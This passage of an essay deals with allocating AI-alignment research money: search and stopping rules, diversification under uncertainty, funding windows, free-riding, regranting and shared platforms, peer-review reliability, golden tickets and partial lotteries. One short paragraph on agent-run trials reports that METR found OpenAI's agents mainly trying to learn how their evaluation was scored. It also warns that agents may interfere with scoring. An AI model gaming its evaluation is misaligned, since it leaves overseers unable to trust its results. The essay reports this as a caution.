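Weitzman also assumed that the searcher must look inside a box before taking it, but grantmakers can fund an agenda without piloting it. In *Whether or not to open Pandora's box*, Doval allowed the searcher to take a box unopened and found that this can change both the best order and the best stopping point. In the example, if the speculative agenda fails its pilot, the funder will choose the steady agenda whether it is worth 5 or 7, so piloting the steady agenda would be a waste. Skipping that pilot raises the expected value of the whole search from 7.75 to 8.5.

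Weitzman's rule, like the Gittins rule, requires the options to be independent. It also requires the odds to be known, and a funder could easily have no idea whether an estimate of one in four should be one in forty.

### Spreading money when nobody knows the odds

The economist Charles Manski has argued that a planner who cannot assign probabilities to the possible outcomes has good reason to diversify. His usual example is a health planner dividing patients between an established treatment and a new one, but the same reasoning applies to dividing money. It uses minimax regret, which means choosing the split that minimizes the largest possible gap between the result and what the best split would have achieved.

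Suppose the established agenda would produce 10 units of progress if it received the whole budget. The new agenda would produce somewhere between 0 and 15, and nobody can say which values are more likely. If the fund gives everything to the established agenda, it could miss out on 5 units. If it gives everything to the new one, it could miss out on 10. If it gives the new agenda a third of the money, the most it can miss out on is 3.3 units, whichever way things turn out. The general formula is:

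share for the new agenda = (best case − established result) / (best case − worst case)

A funder maximizing expected progress would almost never split the money like this, because under almost any odds one agenda has higher expected progress and would get everything. A funder guarding only against the worst case would give the new agenda nothing. Manski also recommends revising the split as results come in, which he calls adaptive diversification. The new agenda's share rises to a half if the first round shows that it would produce at least 5, and falls to zero if the first round shows that it can't produce more than 10.

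The formula's weakness is that it uses limits instead of odds, and somebody has to guess the limits. If the best case is 30, the new agenda's share doubles to two-thirds, and if the best case is 100, the share is 90%. An applicant who can persuade the fund that success would be enormous will get most of the money, however unlikely success is. Using the same best case for every speculative agenda would remove much of the incentive to exaggerate, but would ignore real differences between agendas.

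Sometimes a funder has no basis for telling untried agendas apart. In *Pandora's Box Reopened* (2025), a searcher who faces identical-looking boxes and wants to keep her worst-case regret low can do no better than to pick the next box at random. If her order were predictable, she would do badly whenever the good prizes were in the boxes she always leaves until last. Few funders know this little about their applicants, though some may overestimate how much they know.

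### A model that eliminated exploration

*Research Funding as a Decision Problem Under Heavy-Tailed Uncertainty* (Sorzano and Pueche-Granados, 2026) appears to show that exploring is a mistake for anyone who cares only about impact. The study used the publication records of about 4,400 researchers at 20 institutions over two consecutive five-year periods. For each period, it ranked researchers against colleagues at the same institution on number of publications, citations per publication, and citations to their most-cited publication, then averaged the three rankings into a score between 0 and 1. Scores in the first period predicted scores in the second fairly well, though exceptional successes were hard to predict.

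They then tested ways of dividing a budget based on the first period's scores. One method spreads a share of the money broadly for exploration and concentrates the rest on high scorers. The other is a lottery weighted toward high scorers. They judged each division by multiplying each researcher's share of the budget by their second-period score and adding up the results.

When they searched for the settings that maximized this total, the exploration share fell to zero under both methods. The first method did best at the highest level of concentration they tried, and the best lottery funded 5 of the 4,400 researchers. Sorzano and Pueche-Granados conclude that maximizing impact doesn't lead to exploration, and that a funder who wants exploration must add it as a separate policy goal, alongside aims such as diversity and renewal of the research workforce.

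The result follows from measuring impact as a sum of funding shares multiplied by scores, which is always largest when the money goes to whoever has the highest expected score. The measure assumes that a researcher would do equally well per dollar with a thousand times as much money, although Sorzano and Pueche-Granados cite evidence that returns diminish beyond a certain point. Ranking also removes most of the heavy tail in the paper's title (the tendency of a few publications to attract a huge share of citations), because even someone with a thousand times as many citations as everyone else can't score above 1.

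Most importantly, the test covers a single round of funding, so the funder never uses what it learns. Adding a second round can justify exploration again. Suppose an established agenda scores 0.5, and an untried one has a 25% chance of scoring 0.9 and otherwise scores 0.1. In one round, moving a tenth of the budget to the untried agenda lowers the expected total from 0.50 to 0.48. Over two rounds, the funder can move the whole second budget if the trial succeeds, which raises the expected total to 1.08, against 1.00 without the trial. The trial is therefore worthwhile even if impact is the funder's only goal.

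With diminishing returns, the funder should split the money even within one round. If each agenda's output grew with the square root of its funding, the best split in this example would give the untried agenda about 26%. That is a reason to diversify rather than to explore, because it would hold even if the funder learned nothing.

Sorzano and Pueche-Granados are right that if a funder is in its last round and nobody else will use its findings, it needs a reason other than learning, such as the single-success goal, to back an untried agenda.

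### The time left to use a result

A trial's value depends on how much money the funder can still redirect afterward. The example fund has $10 million to spend in each of four rounds. Its established agenda produces one unit of progress per $1 million. An untried agenda has a one-in-five chance of producing two units per $1 million and otherwise produces nothing.

A $2.5 million trial in the first round would produce 1 unit on average. The same money would produce 2.5 units in the established agenda, so the fund would lose 1.5 units in that round. The trial has a one-in-five chance of letting the fund move $10 million to something twice as good, which adds 2 units on average in each later round. If all three later rounds go ahead as planned, the fund gains an average of 4.5 units after subtracting the first-round loss.

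The later rounds matter only while research results can still influence how people build very capable AI. That influence might end because such AI has arrived, or because AI systems have made the funded research obsolete. The table shows the trial's average net gain for different chances that the influence lasts from one year to the next, and includes an equally informative trial that costs a tenth as much.

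| Yearly chance the window stays open | Even odds that it closes within | Net gain, $2.5M trial | Net gain, $250,000 trial |
|---|---|---|---|
| 90% | 6.6 years | 3.4 | 4.7 |
| 70% | 1.9 years | 1.6 | 2.9 |
| 50% | 1 year | 0.3 | 1.6 |
| 30% | 7 months | −0.7 | 0.7 |

Published views on the length of the window cover most of this range. In November, the AI commentator Zvi wrote in *AI #195* (2026) that superintelligent AI researchers may or may not arrive within a year if current trends continue. *Safety Research and the Allocation of Frontier Compute* (Gan, 2026) uses a scenario in which AI goes from automating coding to outperforming the best human experts in 18 months. Coefficient's leadership speaks of the next few years. If the window has a 50% chance of closing within 18 months, the expensive trial gains about 1.1 units, less than a quarter of what it would gain with no deadline.

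Slow results reduce the value of a trial as much as a short window does. In the 70% row, the trial's net gain falls from 1.6 to 0.2 if it takes two years to produce an answer instead of one. A funder who expects a short window should therefore prefer agendas that can be tested quickly, even though this puts theoretical work at a disadvantage.

A short window also affects when to spend. Gan models an AI company that divides its computing power among capability research, safety research and customers. Safety research builds up knowledge that lowers the risk in every later month, so Gan finds that the company should put computing power into it early. In the main scenario, shifting computing power from customers to safety research early cuts the probability of catastrophe from 75% to 51%. These percentages come from Gan's assumptions about the risk. The model also treats safety research as one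 body of knowledge, so it doesn't show how a funder should divide money among competing agendas. It does suggest that spending $10 million every year may be the wrong schedule for the example fund.

### Trials run by AI agents

Cheap trials matter so much when time is short because, as the table's last column shows, the $250,000 trial is worth running even when the window will probably close within a year. AI agents could cut the cost of many trials to $250,000 or less, and might also return results in weeks.

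Some evidence, including Yu and colleagues' research system, suggests that agents can do the work. Gan used Anthropic's Claude to derive and check the algebra, write the simulation code and edit the draft. Gan also cites three of their own related papers from the same year.

But people will still have to judge each trial. Gan checked all of Claude's output, and agents may interfere with the scoring. The evaluator METR, which investigated the Hugging Face break-in, found that OpenAI's agents seemed mainly to be trying to learn how their evaluation was scored. A funder that runs trials with agents would have to protect its scoring from them.

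Suppose a $625,000 trial includes $600,000 for research and $25,000 for experts to judge it. If agents cut the cost of the research by 95%, the trial costs $55,000, and the example fund can test all 16 agendas for $880,000 instead of $10 million. Further cuts save less and less, because judging each trial still costs $25,000. Halving the remaining research cost would lower the cost of a trial by only 27%. The scarce experts would also have far more results to assess.

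The savings will also be uneven. Agents can run a monitoring experiment many times overnight if its result is measurable. They can also prove a theorem that a computer checks, but a person still has to decide whether the theorem is useful for understanding real systems. A funder that explores wherever trials are cheap will gradually favor the agendas whose results are easiest to measure.

Falling costs can also be a reason to wait. If the expensive trial will cost a tenth as much next year, the example fund can postpone it and put the money into the established agenda in the meantime, but it loses a year in which it could have used the result. With these numbers, paying now is better if the window has at least even odds of lasting more than about two years. Otherwise, waiting is better, because a short window leaves fewer rounds in which to recover the cost of an expensive trial.

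### Free-riding and the dominant funder

So far this section has assumed a single funder. But when one funder pays for a trial and the researchers publish the result, every other funder can use it for free.

Suppose ten funds each have $1 million a year for four years and face the same choice between an established agenda and an untried one. A fund that spends $1 million on a trial of the untried agenda gives up 0.6 units of progress. If the window has a 90% chance of staying open each year, the result is worth about 0.5 units to that fund and about 4.9 to all ten together. A fund that counts only its own results will leave the trial to another fund. If all ten do this, nobody runs the trial, even though the group would gain about eight times as much progress as the one fund would give up.

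Lightcone Infrastructure, which launched the pooled funding scheme Lightcone Commons in July 2026, describes the same problem from the donor's side. Investors want to get into a good project first, while shares are cheap, but donors would rather give last, because if others fund the project they can keep their money for things that only they care about.

Donors who care more about the outcome than their own record have less reason to wait, since they value another funder's success as much as their own. The time horizon that matters to them is the whole field's. The Long-Term Future Fund closed in August 2026 and is spending its last $3.7 million, according to Manifund, including about $900,000 to start a successor. The fund can no longer use what it learns, but backing an untried agenda could still make sense if other funders would act on the result.

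A field with one dominant funder should have less trouble with free-riding. Coefficient Giving provides more than half of the money, so it would get more than half the benefit of any general lesson and has good reason to pay for expensive trials itself. Its grants averaged about $1.8 million in 2025, based on Manifund's figures. Its staff have limited time, so it has reason to leave small exploratory grants to others. In September 2026 it handed its program for people changing careers to BlueDot Impact, a training organization, with a grant to support it.

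So much of the money depends on Coefficient's judgement that a mistake about one agenda would affect most of the field's budget at once. Smaller funders can correct for this only if they reach their own conclusions.

A small funder adds little by supporting an agenda that Coefficient would have funded anyway. It adds more by exploring agendas that Coefficient has missed, but it then has to work out why nobody else has funded them. The agendas may have been overlooked, or several well-informed people may already have turned them down, a problem known as adverse selection.

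With only 0.5% of the money, the example fund could reasonably spend nearly everything on exploration and leave larger funders to scale up whatever works. This works only if the fund publishes its results, including the disappointing ones, and the larger funders read them while there is still time to act.

### Regranting

Donors can explore more widely by letting more people decide what to fund. In regranting, a donor gives a budget to an individual, who chooses grants alone. Manifund's *Where regrantors give* lists 331 such grants by 22 people, worth $5.1 million, or about $15,000 per grant.

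Manifund argues that many people's first $100,000 of grants will do more good than a professional grantmaker's last $100,000, because each person knows of a few good opportunities that others can't see. It starts regrantors with a fixed pot and gives more to those who make exciting grants, which is a bandit strategy with grantmakers as the arms. Its main evidence is about total gain and depends on one success, the early grant to Timaeus. Manifund treats Timaeus's later funding like a rise in a company's share price and calculates that the $143,000 it gave is now worth $7.6 million, more than its whole regranting budget to date.

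Regrantors explore alignment agendas less than you would expect from the number of grants. In the program that ran from April 2025 to June 2026, eight projects received more than half of the $2 million. They included a feature film, a blogging fellowship and Lightcone Infrastructure, which runs the forum LessWrong. These may all be good grants, but none is a trial of an alignment agenda. The regrantors also didn't decide entirely separately, since five of them backed the largest recipient, the research group Forethought.

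Independent decisions also make a bad project more likely to get funded. Suppose a project would do harm, and each of 22 regrantors has a 5% chance of wrongly thinking it good. The chance that at least one of them funds it is about 68%, by the same calculation that made ten long shots look attractive.

In *What concrete mistakes did we/people make around FTX regranting?*, Young (2026) worried in November that the field was returning to the freewheeling regranting of 2022. That year the charitable fund of FTX, a cryptocurrency exchange that later collapsed in a fraud, gave many individuals budgets to distribute as grants. Young, who evaluates grants for Lightcone Commons, was asking for examples of harmful grants and didn't offer a list, so the post is better evidence that Young was concerned than that regranting did harm.

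### Shared funding platforms

Shared platforms are meant to keep many independent judges while letting each see what the others would fund. The oldest in AI safety is the S-process, which the Survival and Flourishing Fund uses. Each recommender estimates how valuable further money would be to each applicant, and software simulates the resulting grants. The recommenders vote on which disagreements to discuss, then revise their estimates. Funders indicate in a similar way how much they want to defer to each recommender.

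A recommender can value a group's first $100,000 much more than its tenth $100,000, so the process can account for the diminishing returns that Sorzano and Pueche-Granados left out. Money spreads to smaller applicants without anyone setting an exploration share.

However, funders can't easily predict where the money will go. In the 2026 main round, the organizers expected the track for freedom-related projects to distribute $2 million to $4 million. According to Manifund, it distributed $31 million, almost half of the round. The chief executive of the company that runs the process acknowledged that the round had caused confusion and delays. A funder who relies on the S-process to support one part of the field could easily find that the money went to another part.

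Lightcone Commons uses a similar method and deals more directly with the problem of going first. When several funders want to support the same project, they share the cost in proportion to their budgets. Suppose a funder with $30 million wants to give a project up to $100,000, and one with $10 million wants to give it up to $150,000. They split the first $100,000 three to one, and the smaller funder pays the remaining $50,000, so each pays $75,000. Jaan Tallinn, an investor and one of the field's largest donors, also pledged $10 million to the first round on the condition that others give $10 million.

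A funder can authorize someone to make immediate grants between rounds. If that person gives a project $10,000 and the next round awards it more, the first $10,000 of the award goes back into their budget for further exploration. This rewards people for finding projects that other evaluators will like within a few months, which is a proxy for the projects' value. It doesn't help agendas that take three years to show their worth.

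The platform charges 5% of each grant, of which 2% goes to evaluators. For the example fund, the fee comes to $500,000 a year, which is most of the cost of one $625,000 trial. The fee gives the fund access to the applications and nearly all the evaluations, which may be a better use of the money than a trial if the fund has few staff.

These arrangements depend on someone still having money to scale up what the explorers find, and a crash in AI shares could remove several of the larger funders at once. A fund that explores expecting others to scale up its successes should reserve enough money to support its most successful project for another year.

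## Ranking proposals and what reviewers can predict

However much money a funder sets aside for exploration, it still has to choose among proposals, usually far more than it can fund. Most research funders ask experts to score the proposals and then fund the ones that score highest. Whether this works better than informal judgment, or even chance, depends on what the experts can predict.

### How the UK Alignment Project chose 60 proposals

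The UK AI Security Institute (AISI), a government research body, launched the Alignment Project in July 2025 with other governments, charities and AI companies. According to UK AISI's *Funding 60 projects to advance AI alignment research*, the first round attracted more than 800 applications from 466 institutions in 42 countries. The project shortlisted 101 and funded 60 with a total of £27 million, or about £450,000 each.

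UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Application Guidance* describes two stages. Applicants first sent a short form, with up to 500 words on the problem, 500 on the planned results and 200 on the budget, and a list of their five most relevant research outputs. AISI specialists called research sponsors judged the forms on five criteria:

- Relevance: the proposal addresses a well-defined problem within the fund's priorities.
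- Feasibility: the team could carry out the plan with the time and money it asks for.
- Innovation: the work goes beyond small improvements to existing research.
- Actionability: the work will have tangible results that somebody can use.
- Capacity: the team has the expertise and track record to deliver.

A proposal had to pass all five, according to UK AISI's *The Alignment Project Clarification Questions* (2025). Each shortlisted team then spent three or four weeks improving its proposal with a research sponsor. A separate panel assessed the full applications, and a selection board made the decisions. AISI kept the sponsors off the panel because they might have argued for the teams they had helped.

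About 700 of the roughly 740 rejections came at the first stage, when reviewers had only the short form. As in sequential halving, the biggest cut used the least evidence. Requiring proposals to pass every criterion works well for removing unsound ones, but it also disadvantages speculative ones. A theoretical idea with no obvious user could fail on actionability, however original it was. AISI also warned applicants that it was less likely to approve people who could not show that they had delivered relevant work, which makes it harder for the fund to discover new researchers.

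UK AISI said that a second round of the Alignment Project would open in summer 2026. It now says on the program's website, *The Alignment Project*, that a similar program is unlikely in 2026, though it expects to offer other academic grants. AISI's chief scientist, Geoffrey Irving, and other members of its alignment team left to found Resolution with the staff of Timaeus. In *Reflections on AISI*, Irving gave family reasons for leaving. Coefficient Giving's $160 million grant to Resolution is more than four times the amount the Alignment Project divided among 60 projects.

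AISI will see what the 60 projects produce, but it has no second round in which to apply the lessons. It also gave no individual feedback to applicants it rejected at the first stage, so they know little about what to change.

### Whether scores predict results

Nobody has tested whether reviewers' scores predict the success of alignment grants. The largest tests come from medicine. Li and Agha (2015) examined more than 130,000 grants that the NIH funded between 1980 and 2008, and found that grants with better review scores consistently produced more publications and citations. Li, writing with Azoulay in *Scientific Grant Funding* (2022), adds that the scores contained information about later output that quantitative measures, such as past publications, did not, and that reviewers contributed most among the top-scoring applications.

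Fang, Bowen and Casadevall (2016), in *NIH peer review percentile scores are poorly predictive of grant productivity*, reanalyzed the same data. The NIH ranks applications by percentile, with lower numbers better, and its institutes seldom fund anything worse than the 20th, so they kept only the 102,740 grants with scores of 20 or better. Among these, the score explained about 1% of the variation in citations. Only grants with scores of 2 or better stood out from the rest, and 17% of those with a perfect score of zero received no citations.

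They also reported an area under the curve (AUC), which here is the chance that a randomly picked grant from the more-cited half had a better score than a randomly picked grant from the less-cited half. The AUC for the NIH scores was 0.54, where 0.50 is no better than a coin toss and 1.00 is perfect prediction.

Both findings can be right. In Fang and colleagues' data, each one-point improvement in percentile went with almost 10 more citations on average, or about 96 between the 15th percentile and the 5th. That is substantial, since the median grant received 128. But citations varied so much between grants (the standard deviation was about 600) that the difference is hard to see in a small group. If one funder backs ten proposals at the 5th percentile and another backs ten at the 15th, the first will get more citations about 64% of the time, assuming the totals roughly follow a bell curve.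 With a thousand proposals each, it would almost always get more. The distinction can therefore be useful to the NIH but nearly useless to a fund that makes ten grants a year.

Scores seem no better at predicting exceptional results. Wang (2026), in *Funding the runners-up beats a golden ticket*, cites a study by Lauer and colleagues (2015) of 6,873 grants from the NIH's heart, lung and blood institute. Scores predicted which grants produced a paper in the top 10% by citations with an AUC of 0.52, where 0.5 is chance. Wang also cites a review of 105 studies, which found that reviewers' judgments are weak predictors of a project's later performance, and that the best-documented effect of peer review is to disadvantage innovative work.

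### Why studies of funded grants mislead

These studies share a limitation. Reviewers score every application, but researchers can usually measure results only for the ones that received money.

Suppose an excellent panel scored all 800 applicants to the Alignment Project, and its scores had a correlation of 0.5 with the applicants' eventual success. If the fund took the 60 highest scorers, the correlation among them would be only about 0.22, because their scores would all be similar. With only 60 projects, a correlation of 0.22 could easily arise by chance, so the fund couldn't tell from their results whether the panel could predict success at all.

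The few grants that funders make below the funding line don't solve the problem. Lindner and Nakamura (2015), whose argument Wang summarizes, pointed out that such grants are not a random sample of the low-scoring proposals. A program officer usually had some other reason to back them. Funders also often renegotiate projects after the review, so the research that produces the results may differ from what the panel scored.

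A US stimulus law temporarily let the National Heart, Lung, and Blood Institute fund 165 grants that fell below its usual cutoff, alongside 458 that qualified normally. Danthi and colleagues (2015) found no clear difference between the two groups in citation impact per million dollars. The groups were too small to show that they were equally good, but the cutoff had not separated obviously strong research from obviously weak research.

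Fang and colleagues' result also applies only to the best fifth of applications. They showed that scores hardly distinguish among these, which is the distinction a funder must make near its funding line, but not that scores fail to separate that fifth from the rest.

### How much reviewers agree

A score that depends heavily on who reviewed the proposal can't predict much. Graves and colleagues (2011), another of the studies that Wang summarizes, used the scores of 2,705 Australian applications to simulate what would have happened with different reviewers. Of the 620 funded grants, 59% would have missed out in some simulations, and only 9% of all applications were funded every time. Most successful applicants therefore owed something to luck, though some of the 59% missed out in only a few simulations.

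Hesselberg, Ulleberg and colleagues (2026), in *Why do reviewers disagree?*, analyzed 134,991 reviews from four Norwegian funders. They measured reliability as the share of the variation in scores that comes from the applications rather than from the reviewers or the circumstances of the review. It averaged between 0.50 and 0.65 across the funders, below the usual standard of 0.75 for good reliability. Consistently harsh or generous reviewers accounted for only about 3% of the disagreement, so correcting for them would barely help. Hesselberg and colleagues expect clearer criteria and a more structured review to help more, but still only a little.

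The other remedy is to use more reviewers. If r is the reliability of one reviewer, the reliability of the average of k reviewers is:

k × r / (1 + (k − 1) × r)

At one Norwegian funder, the reliability of a single reviewer's score (r) was 0.29. Averaging three reviewers' scores would raise it to 0.55, and averaging eight would raise it to 0.77. The Alignment Project would have needed about 800 reviews to get eight for each shortlisted proposal, and about 6,400 to get eight for every application. A funder can probably get enough reviews for good reliability when ranking a shortlist, but not when making the first cut.

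Discussion helps less than one might expect. Azoulay and Li report that Pier and colleagues (2018) found little agreement between reviewers who assessed the same NIH applications. Wang describes an earlier study in which discussion increased agreement within panels but reduced it between them. A panel may therefore reach a consensus that another panel would reject.

Reviewers agree more in some programs. *Peer Review Evaluation Process of Marie Curie Actions*, a study of a European Union fellowship scheme, found very high agreement among experts, usually in groups of three, even before they discussed the proposals. But high agreement doesn't show that the ratings were accurate. In a small field like alignment, reviewers who trained together or work on the same agenda could agree because they share a mistake.

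### Golden tickets

Averaging scores favors proposals that nobody dislikes. Suppose three reviewers give one proposal 6, 6 and 6 out of 10, and another 10, 4 and 3. The first has the higher average, but the second may be the better bet if the reviewer who gave it a 10 has seen something the others missed. A golden ticket lets one reviewer advance a proposal that the rest of the panel would reject.

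Since 2017, Villum Fonden, a Danish foundation, has given each reviewer in one of its programs a golden ticket, a vote that can get a proposal funded on its own. In its 2027 budget request, the US National Science Foundation (NSF) proposes to test golden tickets. Reviewers would have plenty of chances to use them, since 53 of 239 unfunded proposals in Swiss data that Wang examined received at least one vote above the funding line.

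The case for golden tickets is stronger in alignment than in many fields. Only one panel member may understand a proposal in an unusual branch of mathematics, and Wang cites evidence that evaluators mark down work far from their own. Groups also tend to give extra weight to a single negative review. A funder who needs only one agenda to succeed should care more about a proposal's best possible result than about whether everyone finds it acceptable.

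The case against golden tickets is that the lone supporter may be wrong. If the reviewers are equally well informed and make independent errors, the average already uses all the information in their scores, and an isolated 10 is more likely to be a mistake than a discovery. So the value of a golden ticket depends on whether the lone supporter knows something the others don't.

Direct evidence is scarce. The published study of Villum's program examined how grantees perceived risk, but did not test whether reviewers picked better projects with the tickets. Azoulay and Li describe a study of NIH postdoctoral fellowships by Ginther and Heggeness (2020), in which administrators sometimes funded applicants below the cutoff and passed over others above it. The applicants they promoted went on to win less research funding than those they passed over. This result is discouraging, although the overrides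 came from administrators rather than reviewers, and future funding is a narrow measure of success.

### A test on rejected papers

Wang tested the idea on papers submitted to the International Conference on Learning Representations, a leading machine-learning conference. The conference publishes reviewers' scores for both accepted and rejected papers, and many rejected papers are later published elsewhere and cited. These data avoid much of the problem with studies of funded grants.

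Wang used several rules to choose which papers the conference could have added if it had accepted 10% more each year, drawing from the 10,625 it rejected between 2017 and 2024. Wang then compared the chosen papers with a random draw, using each paper's citation percentile after two years among that year's submissions.

One rule imitated a golden ticket by favoring papers with strong support from only one reviewer. It ranked papers by the gap between their highest and second-highest scores, after removing the part of the gap explained by the average score and the number of reviewers.

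| Rule for choosing extra papers | Gain over a lottery (percentile points) | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Highest average score | 6.63 | 4.11 to 8.66 |
| Highest single score | 5.61 | 3.59 to 8.47 |
| Most disagreement between reviewers | 1.91 | −0.26 to 4.29 |
| Strongest lone support | −1.12 | −3.58 to 1.02 |

Ranking by average score beat ranking by lone support by 7.75 percentile points. Lone support did about as well as the lottery, within a five-point margin that Wang set after seeing preliminary results. Wang also compared pairs of papers from the same year with the same average score and number of reviewers, where only one paper had a reviewer who scored it above the estimated acceptance bar. In the 698 pairs with citation data for both papers, the difference was a negligible 0.17 points.

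A reviewer with a real golden ticket would probably spend it on a favorite paper, and ranking by the highest single score (the table's second row) did nearly as well as ranking by the average. So a real golden ticket might well beat a lottery. But the results count against the stronger claim that a lone supporter sees value that the average score misses.

The test also has limits. Wang could find citation records for only 69.8% of the rejected papers. Average score still did better under three different assumptions about the rest, but without such assumptions the data could not settle the comparison. Wang could not observe anyone using a ticket, and a reviewer who has only one may use it more carefully than they assign scores. The reviewers also judged finished papers, which is presumably easier than predicting how a proposed project will turn out.

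Wang also compared average results, while the argument for golden tickets depends on rare, exceptional ones. A rule could do no better than chance on average and still find more of the exceptional papers. For a funder who needs only one success, whether this happens is the most important question that Wang's data leave open.

Reviewer disagreement may not identify the proposals with a wide range of possible outcomes, which Weitzman's rule favors. Wang found no clear advantage over a lottery from choosing the papers that reviewers disagreed about most. Barnett and colleagues (2018), in *Do funding applications where peer reviewers disagree have higher citations?*, found no link between disagreement and citations, but they studied only the 227 funded applications out of 2,063, and the most divisive proposals were probably among those rejected.

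For now, a fund with money for a few more grants should probably go down its existing ranking instead of handing out golden tickets. Giving ten reviewers one $625,000 ticket each could also commit $6.25 million of the example fund's $10 million round. When only one reviewer on a panel is enthusiastic about a proposal, the fund could more cheaply ask another specialist in the same subject to review it. If the second specialist is also enthusiastic, the other reviewers may have missed something.

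### Citations and alignment value

Almost all of this evidence measures success by citations, but an alignment funder wants research that makes AI systems safer. A citation shows only that another researcher found a reason to mention the work. A monitoring method that one company quietly adopts could matter more than a highly cited paper that nobody uses, and some research is highly cited because it makes AI systems more capable.

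Citations also can't settle disputes about the agendas themselves. Shlegeris objects that ambitious interpretability research drew people away from other work. Many citations to that research would not refute his objection and might support it, since popular work attracts more people.

The studies are still useful to an alignment funder. Citations should be among the easier outcomes for reviewers to predict, because reviewers come from the same community that later cites the work. If they predict citations poorly, they are unlikely to do better at predicting which research will make AI safer, because those results arrive later and experts disagree about what would count as success. Wang's results are probably the most relevant, because they come from machine learning, but they too measure only what other researchers noticed within two or three years.

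### Which distinctions to trust

A reasonable rule of thumb is to trust a panel to reject clearly weak proposals and spot a few outstanding ones, but not to rank the rest.

The evidence for the first part is weaker than its popularity suggests, because funders rarely fund proposals that reviewers consider flawed, so they rarely learn how those proposals would have turned out. Wang's data help, since average scores were somewhat informative even among rejected papers. For the second part, Fang and colleagues found that proposals with the very best NIH scores stood out, and Wang's average-score rule had its largest gain, 10.69 points, when it selected the fewest papers.

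To find the proposals in between, a funder can remove each reviewer's score in turn and see whether the decision changes. Suppose the funding line is an average of 5.2 out of 7:

| Proposal | Scores | Average | Range of averages with one score removed | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 7, 6, 6 | 6.3 | 6.0 to 6.5 | Fund |
| B | 6, 6, 4 | 5.3 | 5.0 to 6.0 | Too close to call |
| C | 5, 5, 3 | 4.3 | 4.0 to 5.0 | Reject |

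The funder should treat proposals like B as tied and choose among them another way, such as a partial lottery. The check is crude with only three reviewers, and it can't detect a mistake they all share.

Scores are probably also more useful for comparing proposals within an agenda than between agendas. Two interpretability specialists may agree on which of two interpretability proposals is better designed, but a comparison with a theoretical proposal depends mostly on what each reviewer already thinks of the two agendas. A funder can reduce this problem by setting a budget for each agenda first, then asking panels to choose among the proposals within it.

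## Using a lottery for close calls

A review panel often can't tell whether the proposals just above the funding cutoff are better than those just below it. In a partial lottery, the fund picks among these proposals at random, but only after reviewers have judged all of them fundable.

### The procedure

A fund can run a partial lottery in four steps:

1. Screen: reviewers reject every proposal they consider unsound or potentially harmful.
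2. Set the band: the fund identifies the proposals too close to the funding line to separate, accepts everything clearly above them and rejects everything clearly below.
3. Draw: it picks winners at random from the band until the money runs out.
4. Announce: it publishes the results, having published the rule before anyone applied.

The Austrian Science Fund (FWF) uses a version of this in 1000 Ideas, a program for small, risky projects (Vingre, Machado and colleagues, 2026, *Process and Impact Evaluation of FWF's 1000 Ideas program*). Two members of the fund's scientific board score each anonymous application, and an international jury then focuses on the best ones, about 50 to 60 out of 220 in one recent call. The jury recommends some for immediate funding and puts others in a pool of proposals worth funding. The board confirms the first group, then draws about the same number of winners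 from the pool using sealed letters.

FWF doesn't tell winners whether they won outright or in the draw, so a grant won by lottery doesn't look inferior on a researcher's record. Valdivia (2021), in *A Lottery for the Republic of Science*, instead proposes naming every finalist, since the panel considers the losers of the draw as good as the winners. Valdivia also proposes doubling a finalist's odds after each unlucky draw, provided that the next proposal is new. A public list of unlucky finalists would also help in AI safety, which is short of grantmakers, because other funders could pick from it without repeating the whole evaluation.

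### Who enters the draw, and at what odds

Suppose a fund can afford one more grant and has four proposals, which reviewers have scored out of 7. For each proposal, the fund has an estimated score and a range of plausible scores, perhaps from the lowest reviewer score to the highest. The last four columns show each proposal's chance of winning under different designs.

| Proposal | Estimate | Plausible range | Threshold lottery | Swiss band | MERIT | Smooth lottery |
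|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 6.0 | 5.0 to 7.0 | 25% | 50% | 33% | 50% |
| B | 5.5 | 4.5 to 6.5 | 25% | 50% | 33% | 33% |
| C | 5.0 | 4.2 to 5.8 | 25% | 0% | 33% | 17% |
| D | 4.0 | 3.5 to 4.5 | 25% | 0% | 0% | 0% |

A threshold lottery is the simplest design. The fund sets a minimum score, here 4, and every proposal that reaches it has the same chance of being funded. The Health Research Council of New Zealand, the Volkswagen Foundation and the British Academy all use this method. Reviewers don't have to rank proposals they can't tell apart, but the method ignores clear differences. D has the same chance as A, even though A's lowest plausible score is above D's highest.

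The Swiss National Science Foundation protects clearly better proposals by limiting the draw to a band around the funding line. *Rethinking the Funding Line at the Swiss National Science Foundation* (Heyard, Ott and colleagues, 2021) describes the method. A statistical model splits each score into the proposal's quality, the reviewer's harshness and random error. The funder then calculates each proposal's expected rank, which is 1 plus the sum of the probabilities that each competitor is better. If B has a 30% chance of being better than A, and C a 10% chance, A's expected rank is 1.4. The funder sets a provisional line at the rank of the last proposal it can afford, and draws among the proposals whose plausible ranks include that line. The example uses scores instead of ranks for simplicity. Its line is at 6.0, so only A and B enter the draw.

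The width of the band depends on how cautious the funder wants to be. Heyard and colleagues used ranges with a 50% chance of containing the true rank, and call this a political choice that keeps the draw small. Ranges of 95% would put many more proposals in the draw.

The Swiss band gives C no chance, yet C could be the best of the four, since its true score might be 5.8 and A's only 5.0. *A Principled Approach to Randomized Selection under Uncertainty* (Goldberg, Fanti and Shah, 2025) introduces a method called MERIT to deal with this. MERIT sets the odds to maximize the average number of truly top proposals funded under the least favorable ranking that the ranges allow. Also, if one proposal's range lies entirely above another's, the fund can't accept the weaker without the stronger. A, B and C could each be the best, so each gets a one-in-three chance. D can't be better than A, so it gets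 none. MERIT's drawback is that it doesn't use the estimates, and so gives C the same chance as A.

In all three designs, a small change in one reviewer's score can also cause a large change in the chance of funding. If one of C's three reviewers adds a point, C's range moves up by a third of a point and now includes 6.0, so its chance under the Swiss method goes from 0% to 33%. In *Smooth Partial Lotteries for Stable Randomized Selection*, Goldberg, Fanti and Shah (2026) found jumps of more than 30 percentage points after one-point changes in real reviews from two machine-learning conferences and the Swiss foundation. Such jumps defeat much of the purpose of a lottery, which is supposed to make small differences in scores matter less.

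Under their alternative, each proposal's chance of funding rises in a straight line with its score, between limits of 0% and 100%. The fund chooses the slope, then shifts the line up or down until the chances add up to the number of grants. In the example, the slope is 33 percentage points per point of score, and the reviewer's extra point for C now raises its chance from 17% to 24%. A steep slope is close to funding only the top scorers, and a nearly flat one is close to an equal lottery among all proposals. Unlike MERIT, this design assumes that a one-point difference means roughly the same thing anywhere on the scale.

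MERIT makes more sense for a fund that doesn't know how its reviewers use the scoring scale, while the smooth lottery is better for one that worries about a single careless or partisan review. In a small round, I expect the choice between them to matter less than whether to hold a lottery at all.

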